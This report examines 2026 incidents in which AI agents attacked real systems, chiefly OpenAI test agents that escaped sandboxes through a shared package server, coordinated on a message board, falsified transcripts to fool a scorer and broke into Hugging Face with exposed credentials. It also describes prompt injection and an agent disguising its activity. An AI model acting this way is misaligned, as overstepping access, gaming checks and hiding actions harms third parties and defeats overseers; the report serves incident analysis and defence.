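# Loss of control over AI agents that can attack computer systems, and what developers who deploy agents can do about it

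## What it means to lose control of an agent with network and system access

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines an AI agent as an AI model connected to tools and designed to act over many steps on its own. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and test computer networks for weaknesses. In 2026 several agents broke into real computer systems that their operators, the people or organisations that set their tasks, had not meant them to access. In the best-known case, in July, agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed their own cases within about two weeks. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity",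 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

Most of the conditions were ordinary, and they exist whenever a developer lets an agent run commands on a machine with a network connection and a saved password.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own reads and writes text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory and carries out its actions. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model writes back a request, such as to run a command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the harness stops it. A long task can involve thousands of actions, and no person reviews each one before the next unless the operator has arranged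 for it.

The model therefore learns about its surroundings only from its instructions and the text its tools return. If the instructions describe the machine wrongly, the model has to work out the truth from indirect signs. Likewise, the agent affects the world only through the harness and the programs the harness starts. A limit placed there applies no matter what the model writes, unless the limit has a flaw the agent can find.

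An agent's tools determine how much it can do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists a shell (a program that runs typed commands), the programming language Python, a browser and the ability to install software packages.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing build. A build automatically turns source code into a working program and tests it. If the agent can only read and edit the project's files, it reads the error message, changes a line and waits for the next build. At worst, it writes bad code, which a reviewer can reject.

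With a shell, the agent can do anything on the machine that its user account can do. It can read files outside the project, delete them, start other programs and list the settings that those programs use. The agent may need some of this access, since the fault could lie in a missing library and not in the code. With a network connection, it can download the library, but it can also send data out and contact any machine that answers, inside the company or beyond it. The agent may also find a stored credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the right to use an account or system. Build machines often hold one so that they can fetch private code or publish the finished program. An agent that finds this credential can act in the company's name on every service that accepts it, and its login will appear valid.

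Shell access, network access and tokens each make the others more powerful. An agent can find a token through the shell and use it to log in to a service over the network, so a job that began with one error message can end in a customer database. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a real case that began in much the same way, in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, read all of the machine's variables instead, and leaked live passwords. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne says that once an agent has tools, identities and outside systems to work with, "the blast radius of a mistake can increase significantly". In the same article, the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata says that an agent can make one wrong decision and then take further actions that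 build on it.

### Scope, sandbox and loss of control

An agent's scope is the set of systems, data and actions that the operator means it to use for a task. For the failing build, that might be the project's files, the build command and one public library registry. Operators seldom write all of this down, so what they intend, what the instructions state and what the machine permits can differ. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a gap in AISI's tests. AISI meant the agents to attack only a simulated network, which the instructions named, but the machines also had open internet access, and the instructions did not explain how the agents could use it. An agent can therefore leave its scope without breaking a written rule or bypassing a technical barrier.

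A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it away from everything else. Only some of the 2026 cases were sandbox escapes, though press coverage has tended to treat them all that way. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's agents used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and its *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox into the institute's own systems.

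Loss of control, as used here, means that an agent acts outside its scope and the operator does not notice or cannot promptly stop it. Both conditions are necessary. If an agent tries a forbidden command and the machine refuses it, the agent has misbehaved but the operator still has control. How long the operator lacks control matters a good deal. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that in July, Hugging Face shut the intruders out after two days and announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. AISI contained its agents within about an hour of discovery, but by then they had been at work for up to three days.

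Writers on AI safety also use "loss of control" to mean a future in which people permanently lose the ability to correct AI systems or switch them off. The cases in this report are local and temporary.

### Four routes out of scope

Developers can lose control of an agent when its reasoning rests on a false assumption about its situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests whose instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, and when they came upon real companies' systems, they attacked them as part of the exercise. The operator had told the models to attack, but the instructions were wrong about the network. This error does not explain everything that happened, because in four runs the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the target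 was real and continued the attack.

Agents also leave their scope to get around obstacles, such as a missing file or a refused request. This persistence is much of what makes an agent useful, but it can also turn into reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, and some of its own instructions had wrongly led agents to conclude that no solution existed within the scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

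The same thing can happen on a trivial errand. A Melbourne user of the assistant software OpenClaw asked his agent to get him a place in a popular early-morning gym class, according to CybersecAsia's *First autonomous agentic attack documented in Australia* (2026). The agent altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian government's cyber security agency notes that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not undo it (ASD, 2026).

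An outsider can also redirect an agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a comment in a program, so that the agent follows them. The attack works because the model receives both the operator's orders and the contents of the page as text. AISI's agents tried this themselves, planting instructions where other people's coding assistants might read them. Agents can redirect one another in a similar way. In an independent investigation, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) traced how agents in the July intrusion came across messages from other agents and joined the attack. The safety group Redwood Research counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

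In the fourth route, the operator is an attacker whose agent does more than the attacker wanted. A criminal may send an agent to steal from one firm, and the agent may spread to a hospital that the criminal would have preferred to leave alone. OpenAI's technical report warns that attackers may adopt collectives of autonomous agents, but the case for this route rests more on reasoning and older malware than on any documented agent incident. For example, the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988 because it copied itself far more aggressively than its author had planned.

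### Bugs, misuse and aims of the model's own

A software bug has a specific location and usually produces the same fault under the same conditions. An agent can act outside its scope even when every program around it works as designed, and its behaviour varies between runs of the same set-up. AISI ran its challenge 122 times and found out-of-scope actions in 10 runs. Anthropic found that six of 141,006 runs reached real organisations. The two counts aren't comparable because the tests and the openings differed. Bugs still matter because they can provide such openings. Closing the network would have kept Anthropic's misinformed agents inside their exercise, but it is less effective against an agent that works around obstacles, since that agent may look for another opening. A planted instruction can work without any faulty code if a model reads and follows it, and an attacker's agent can exceed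 its orders even when all the attacker's software works correctly.

Deliberate misuse requires somebody who intends the harm, but nobody intends it when an agent acts on a false belief or works around an obstacle. When an outsider takes over an agent, the outsider intends harm and the operator does not. An attacker whose agent exceeds its orders intended some harm, but not the harm the agent caused. Intent affects which defences help, so refusing malicious customers does not protect an honest developer whose agent causes harm while working on a broken build. Filters that inspect an agent's actions are more useful in that case, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests.

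None of the three operators attributes its incident to a goal of the model's own. OpenAI calls the July actions a byproduct of attempts to solve the test, AISI explains its agents' conduct as an effort to complete the task, and Anthropic saw no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". The operators are interpreting their own failures, and two of the three sell the models. Outside experts in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) disagreed over the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it because the agent did what OpenAI asked, although it cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it for behaviour that went far beyond OpenAI's intentions, without implying malicious goals. They disagree less than it seems, since both trace the agent's goal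 to OpenAI, but Hobbhahn holds that hacking another company was never an acceptable way to achieve it.

Knowing that a person gave an agent its goal is only somewhat reassuring. When people publicly challenged a code change that one of AISI's agents had proposed, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One would expect such concealment from a system with a hidden aim, but this agent was carrying out an assigned exercise. AISI cannot say with certainty when the agent understood that its actions were real. When someone takes over an agent or uses it for crime, the harmful aim is that person's, but an observer who sees only the agent's actions may have trouble telling whose aim they serve.

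### Why security tests supply so many of the cases

In security tests, testers instruct agents to attack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and the tester prescribes no method. The test that OpenAI was running in July prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to its public statement on the incident. An agent told to attack can do harm simply by attacking the wrong target, whereas an agent trying to fix a failing software build would first have to start attacking something.

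Testers also turn safeguards off. AI companies usually run the models they sell with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity, and a test that left them on would partly measure the filters. OpenAI ran its July tests without its usual cyber safeguards. AISI disabled the classifiers and allowed internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring, though they kept their safety training. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that such testing was "totally normal" and that the change was in the models' capability.

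Some of the imbalance probably arises because some companies check for incidents more than others. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing stored transcripts, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Few companies are likely to review their coding assistants' logs this way. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) cites a Salt Security survey in which nearly half of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected an unauthorised agent action in the past year. The survey is weak evidence of frequency because it counts suspicions and Salt Security sells security products.

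In early August AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The gym booking became public within days, and later reports involved tasks unrelated to hacking. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian government portal in June, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that two state bodies were also breached. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents on a web-research test that edited public wikis to pass thousands of messages to one another. Cross also reports that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip and exploited a flaw in a state website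 to get data without paying. Agents can evidently attack systems without being ordered to, although OpenAI's Australian and wiki cases arose in training or testing, not in a product.

The table lists the main public cases of 2026, which range in seriousness from the theft of credentials to the unwelcome use of public pages. It also includes tests of models from Meta, Moonshot AI and Google, and a further test of OpenAI's models by the testing firm Irregular. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* that, in the Google case, Gemini entered the protected systems of three companies.

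| Date | Operator | Task | What the agents reached | Who noticed or reported it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic, with the testing firm Irregular | Capture-the-flag exercises | Production systems of three organisations | Anthropic, in a review on 23–24 July | Anthropic |
| 18 June | OpenAI | Research on public medicine spending | An Australian Medicare data portal | OpenAI, in mid-August | TechSpot; Smalley and Greig |
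| 8–13 July | OpenAI | Security test | Hugging Face's production servers | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI; *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* |
| 25–28 July | AISI | Capture-the-flag exercise | An open-source project, its maintainer and other outside services | AISI's security monitoring | AISI |
| Reported to OpenAI 29 July | Irregular, testing OpenAI models | Capture-the-flag exercise | A real website that shared the fictional target's name | Irregular | OpenAI |
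| Disclosed 5 August | Meta | Security test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model | An outside company's systems | Meta | TechTarget |
| Reported in August | Testers of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | Test challenge | The code-sharing site GitHub, in search of answers | Researchers | TechTarget |
| Reported 10 August | A private user in Melbourne | Booking a gym class | The gym's booking system and waiting list | ABC News, citing the user | ASD; CybersecAsia |
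| Reported 4 September | OpenAI | Web-research test | Public wikis | Four outside researchers | Willison |
| Reported 19 September | Testers of Google's Gemini | Security test | Protected systems of three companies | Fox Business | Sinkewicz |

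## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The July intrusion is the best-documented case because three groups examined it from different records. Hugging Face used its own logs and logs it recovered from a machine the intruders had used. OpenAI, which had run the test, could see inside its own network. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, which was far too little time to read all the text, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught several errors in the agents' work and expect they missed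 others.

### The test and the server that linked its sandboxes

The test was ExploitGym, a published benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI ran it without the involvement of the benchmark's maintainers. Each task gives an agent a target program with a specified weakness. The agent has to turn that weakness into a working attack and retrieve a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. The instructions allowed agents to attack only through the specified weakness, although many of the tasks can't be solved that way.

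Two OpenAI models took part. One was a research model trained for persistence and for work with other agents, among other abilities. A few staff used it, and OpenAI never planned to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable size that OpenAI sells. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the attacking agents to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The few GPT-5.6 Sol agents still did damage. According to OpenAI, one of them repeated the technique for running commands on a Hugging Face machine, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

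OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, and each had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. But the agents sometimes had to install software, so the sandboxes could reach an internal package server. This server ran Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches software packages from the internet and keeps copies.

The server undid the sandboxes' isolation in two ways. It did not hide one user's activity from another, and many sandboxes used the same credential to access it, so agents could notice anything another agent left there. It also had the internet connection that the sandboxes lacked, so an agent that could make the server send a request could reach the internet through it.

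### The first notes, an alert and an outage

Agents began to use the server in these ways two months before the attack, while OpenAI was still training them. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open. It tried and failed to make the package server fetch them, but the attempt left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent needed a missing file, reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a note asking for an upload. The next day, agents that found such notes added their own. By 26 May some agents were reaching the internet through the server, partly by using what they had read there. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and getting online.

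As part of this early activity, agents created a repository (a store for code or data) on Hugging Face on 26 May, using credentials that the platform's users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence that connects this with the July attack.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym exploited a flaw in the package server to gain administrator rights over it. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Heavy activity continued for another week and took the server down late on 4 July.

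The outage led responders to look more closely, and on 5 July they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took the server offline, blocked the known flaw and removed the shared credential from new runs. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, although OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under 8 July. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages. The leaders handling the outage did not know what those messages meant, and tests resumed on 7 July.

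### About 1,200 agents on one message board

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, many with budgets large enough to run for days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server. Later that day they found a new way to leave messages, using folder names. The main message board began at about 23:00, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

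By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues took these figures from a copy of the board, so the figures are more reliable than most of the findings about the agents' motives. These agents were a small share of all those OpenAI had launched, and most had impossible tasks.

The agents obtained their flags almost at once by working out from published material how ExploitGym generates them. One agent confirmed the method against its own target. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents had obtained them. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag illegitimately. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned". To make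 their results look legitimate, hundreds of them tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the scoring.

Much of this work came from one coordinator. PHASEONE10841, which had the same task but a much smaller budget, gave it a file of notes. During its active periods, the coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of these assignments, so 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

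Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer could proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning it would be unable to recover its target program. Another tried to force its own sandbox to restart and never reported back. Other agents then warned against repeating the test.

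The sacrifices gave the agents information that none could have gathered alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. Several agents left behind small programs that would report to the board when the scorer ran, and one of these reported the beginning of the scoring command. Other agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran a different one. Wijk and colleagues found such falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All those found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people, though the search could have missed more skilful forgeries.

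As the board grew, the agents developed rules for it. They named owners for shared tools, set up personal mailboxes, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from acting. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, and at least 19 agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead. OpenAI quotes another complaining that its peers had ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues also suspect that their GPT-5.6 readers exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which is some reason to doubt the more impressive stories.

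Agents also treated messages from their peers as permission. According to OpenAI, one agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its task did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as though someone with authority had approved. Occasionally, a peer's message restrained an agent instead. One agent asked the board whether it could use a system the agents had hacked to email the owner of a restricted dataset. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first dropped the idea.

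A few agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but many others joined even though they recognised that it was outside their task. One of them gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

### The intrusion

On 9 July, agents took over a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI's network, with freer internet access than they had through the package server. The same day, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that held records of an AI model attempting CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. PHASEONE10841 asked on the board for Hugging Face credentials.

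Another agent found some on 10 July, exposed on the public internet. OpenAI counts 14, all of which allowed changes to the platform, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Either number was enough for the attack that followed. Early on 11 July the agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files, including credentials for the live systems that run the service.

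News of this drew agents away from their other projects. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began soon took part. Including later arrivals, about 700 agents participated. At about 16:00 UTC, an agent ran its own commands on a worker, a machine that processes the datasets users upload. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, the groups of machines on which Hugging Face runs its services. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

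From these machines the agents collected more credentials, including ones for Hugging Face's private network, its cloud accounts and its staff messaging platform. On 12 July they downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file. They also copied four private code repositories, doing most of the copying shortly after midnight on 13 July. One agent altered a private repository and opened a draft request to add its change to the main code, but nobody merged it.

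The attack shrank at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had picked out as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and contacted Modal to cut off the hijacked application. One agent took the resulting error message as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

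### What the agents left untouched

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with its public models, datasets and applications, and that it checked its published software packages and found them clean. The company later released a detailed timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. According to the timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all with names and files that suggest ExploitGym or CyberGym material. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries.

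OpenAI reports that the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products. The agents broke into one Modal customer's application, but not into Modal's platform. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

The agents had much wider access than this list of their actions suggests. They held credentials for Hugging Face's production databases and had shown that they could change its computing infrastructure. Harm to customers stayed small largely because the agents were looking for benchmark material. An intruder with the same access who wanted customer data could have done far more harm.

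### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to separate real security signals from routine noise. It then used other models to reconstruct the attack from the logs. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender's analysis of attack commands from an attack, so the company ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, starting two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on the hijacked Modal application.

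In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face suggested that the agents might have come from a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open model without any. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

OpenAI's agents were still active at that point, now inside the company's own research network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity around the package server. Agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster that afternoon, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Some of the agents active that day ran on yet another internal model. They regained administrator rights over the package server with keys and code that earlier agents had left in its storage, so stopping the earlier agents would still have left those keys and code for others to use.

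The connection to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when responders found the company's credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage and asked it to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, a detail that Willison (2026) singles out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

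OpenAI made its role public the next day. Its announcement called the research model a "pre-release model", but a week later the company corrected this to a prototype it had never meant to release. Because of the first wording, the incident could be confused with a separate one, in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described that incident one day before the announcement.

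### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. In its first announcement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Hugging Face inferred from the recorded commands that the agents were trying to steal the answers instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI kept to this account in its technical report of 26 August. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues, published the same day, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn, from records of other ExploitGym runs, how the scorer worked and how to get past it.

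The evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. An AI system read their transcripts and labelled each agent's reasons, using as many labels as applied. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

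The split is approximate because the investigators had no time to check the labels closely and the two motives overlap. An agent might want the transcript of an earlier run for the answer in it or for clues to how the scorer had judged it. Agents that joined later may have had other reasons. Many had no definite plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines hoped to find logs of earlier attempts at its task and thought that it could "help broader ecosystem", apparently meaning the other agents.

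Even so, the agents' concern with the scorer better explains why the attack went ahead than a search for answers does. The agents could already produce their flags, and many were convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. A stolen answer would have been of little use to them without a way past the check they imagined. The two aims are hard to distinguish in Hugging Face's logs, because an agent looking for either answers or scoring records would have searched the same benchmark datasets. The transcripts are better evidence of the agents' aims because they contain their stated reasons, though a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behavior.

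OpenAI comes close to the same view in the summary it published with its technical report. It acknowledges that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since everyone involved agrees that the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

The agents had a way to produce the answers by 9 July, but they still broke into Hugging Face on 11 July because of a check that OpenAI's scorer never made. This matters to anyone who designs such a test, because better protection of the answers might have removed the agents' reason to attack if they had wanted only the answers.

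## Judging how readily an agent goes past its instructions

A benchmark score measures what a model can do. Before giving a model a shell and a network connection, a developer also needs to know what it tends to do when it can't finish a job by permitted means. Safety researchers call this tendency the model's propensity, as opposed to its capability. Propensity varies with the task, the instructions and the length of the run.

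Most of the evidence on what makes an agent more likely to go past its instructions comes from the July runs and from the training of the research model used in them. It covers only two OpenAI models, mostly on one hacking test. The research model supplied about 95% of the attacking agents, but outsiders don't know how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so they can't tell which model was quicker to break the rules.

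### Tasks with no permitted solution

OpenAI reviewed its many attempts at ExploitGym and found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that had been solved. Because 93% is a rounded figure, the true ratio could be between about 44 and 51.

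Some of this gap may reflect time rather than difficulty. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so agents with unsolvable tasks run longer and have more chances to come across the board. But the transcripts also contain direct evidence that an impossible task changes what an agent does. The agent that started the main board had known for seven hours that it could create folders on the package server. According to Wijk and colleagues, it used them to ask other agents for help only after concluding that the specified weakness could not give it the flag.

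Whether a model solves a task doesn't reliably show whether the task has a legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be attacked through the specified weakness. If the estimate is right, models have produced correct answers for at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution. A high score on such a test may partly measure behaviour that a developer wants to avoid.

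Operators usually set impossible tasks by accident. On 8 May, for example, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to fill in from documents that the agent could not open. An expired password or a test that contradicts the specification can also make an ordinary coding job impossible. A developer can't remove every such fault in advance, so it is worth finding out how the model reacts to one. Ideally, the agent stops and reports what is missing.

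### Long runs and high reasoning effort

OpenAI gave its July agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up and often turned to more forbidden methods as a run went on.

An agent may become less scrupulous once it has run out of legitimate ideas. But a longer run would produce more violations even if the agent's inclination never changed. If an agent has a 1% chance of leaving its scope in any given hour, it has about a 21% chance of doing so at least once in 24 hours. OpenAI's comparison by reasoning effort can't fully separate these two effects, although its observation that methods grew worse over time suggests that agents do become less scrupulous.

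A short trial will underestimate the risk of a long job. A developer who plans to let an agent work overnight should test it overnight, at the same effort setting. Customers pay partly for persistence, so a model's maker has little reason to train it away.

### Shortcuts that earned a reward in training

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. If the program checks only the result, an attempt that reaches it by a forbidden method scores as high as one that uses a permitted method.

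OpenAI searched the reasoning its models wrote during past training runs and found cases of agents going past their instructions. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the code into its answer and received the reward. Another had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time, although the site offered no way to set it. The agent explored its machine, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and the scoring program rewarded that too.

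OpenAI reports that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that probing of the surrounding infrastructure increased over part of one of them. Most of the cheating was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that a user may want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training. It tries to repair faulty training tasks, but at the scale of its training it can't ensure that every task is solvable as intended.

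These findings fit the theory that training taught the models to go past their instructions, but they don't prove it. OpenAI examined runs that had already gone wrong and describes no comparison run in which forbidden shortcuts earned no reward. An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI comes closer to testing the theory. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more.

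Greater skill alone would not obviously produce that result, because a more skilful model could just as easily serve its users better. The result also resembles what happened in July, when hundreds of agents worked to satisfy a scorer that they had largely imagined. However, the experiment measured whom a model tries to please, not whether it will break into a server to do so.

A developer who buys access to a model can't inspect its training, but can ask its maker whether the maker counts out-of-scope actions during training, whether such actions can still earn a reward, and how the released model behaves when a task has no solution. OpenAI now plans to discourage misaligned behaviour more consistently during training, to set thresholds at which it will intervene in a run, and to test models that it uses only internally.

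### Other agents already doing it

Nearly all the agents that were established on the message board in July joined the attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts partly support peer influence as an explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined. It labelled 25 as acting on an assignment or an agreed division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. More were labelled as having a broad interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials (66) or as exploring opportunistically (44). The labels are rough and overlap.

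Participation stood at about 20% until one agent confirmed a working way to read files from a Hugging Face server, and then it climbed rapidly. This timing suggests that agents joined partly because others had and partly because they knew of a method that worked.

OpenAI traces the habit of cooperating to its own training, which teaches models to delegate work to one another through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool improvised their own channel, and training reinforced this. In one run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

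Teams of agents can behave worse than single agents, even when their operator has set them up to work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on software and consulting tasks, and attributes much of the gap in safety to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Results improved when the researchers named one agent as safety lead, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification. Developers who plan to run agents in teams should test them in teams, because good results from a single agent may not carry over.

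### What the agents knew about their limits

Better information would help an agent that leaves its scope by mistake, but the July agents mostly had that information already. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, and found that the agents often said so in writing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of its task.

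This knowledge rarely changed what the agents did. One agent recognised another's uploads as malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another held a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided that doing so would be unethical, but it kept using other stolen credentials. None alerted a human. Among the few that considered it, some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others reasoned that they had no way to report, but they didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns with other agents on the message board instead.

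These transcripts can't show how often agents refuse overall. OpenAI selected the transcripts it gave the investigators for signs of the intrusion or use of the board, so an agent that noticed an opening in the sandbox and left it alone would probably not appear among them. Even so, the findings are evidence against the simple method of vetting a model by describing a situation and asking whether the action would be allowed, because many of the July agents would have answered correctly.

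### Data-gathering agents that turned to hacking

Agents have also gone beyond what they were allowed to do on tasks unrelated to security. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had been using urlquery to get around limits on their own web access since at least 6 March. Urlquery is a security service that opens web addresses for users and records what happens. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published through the AI oversight research lab Transluce, is based on the service's public records.

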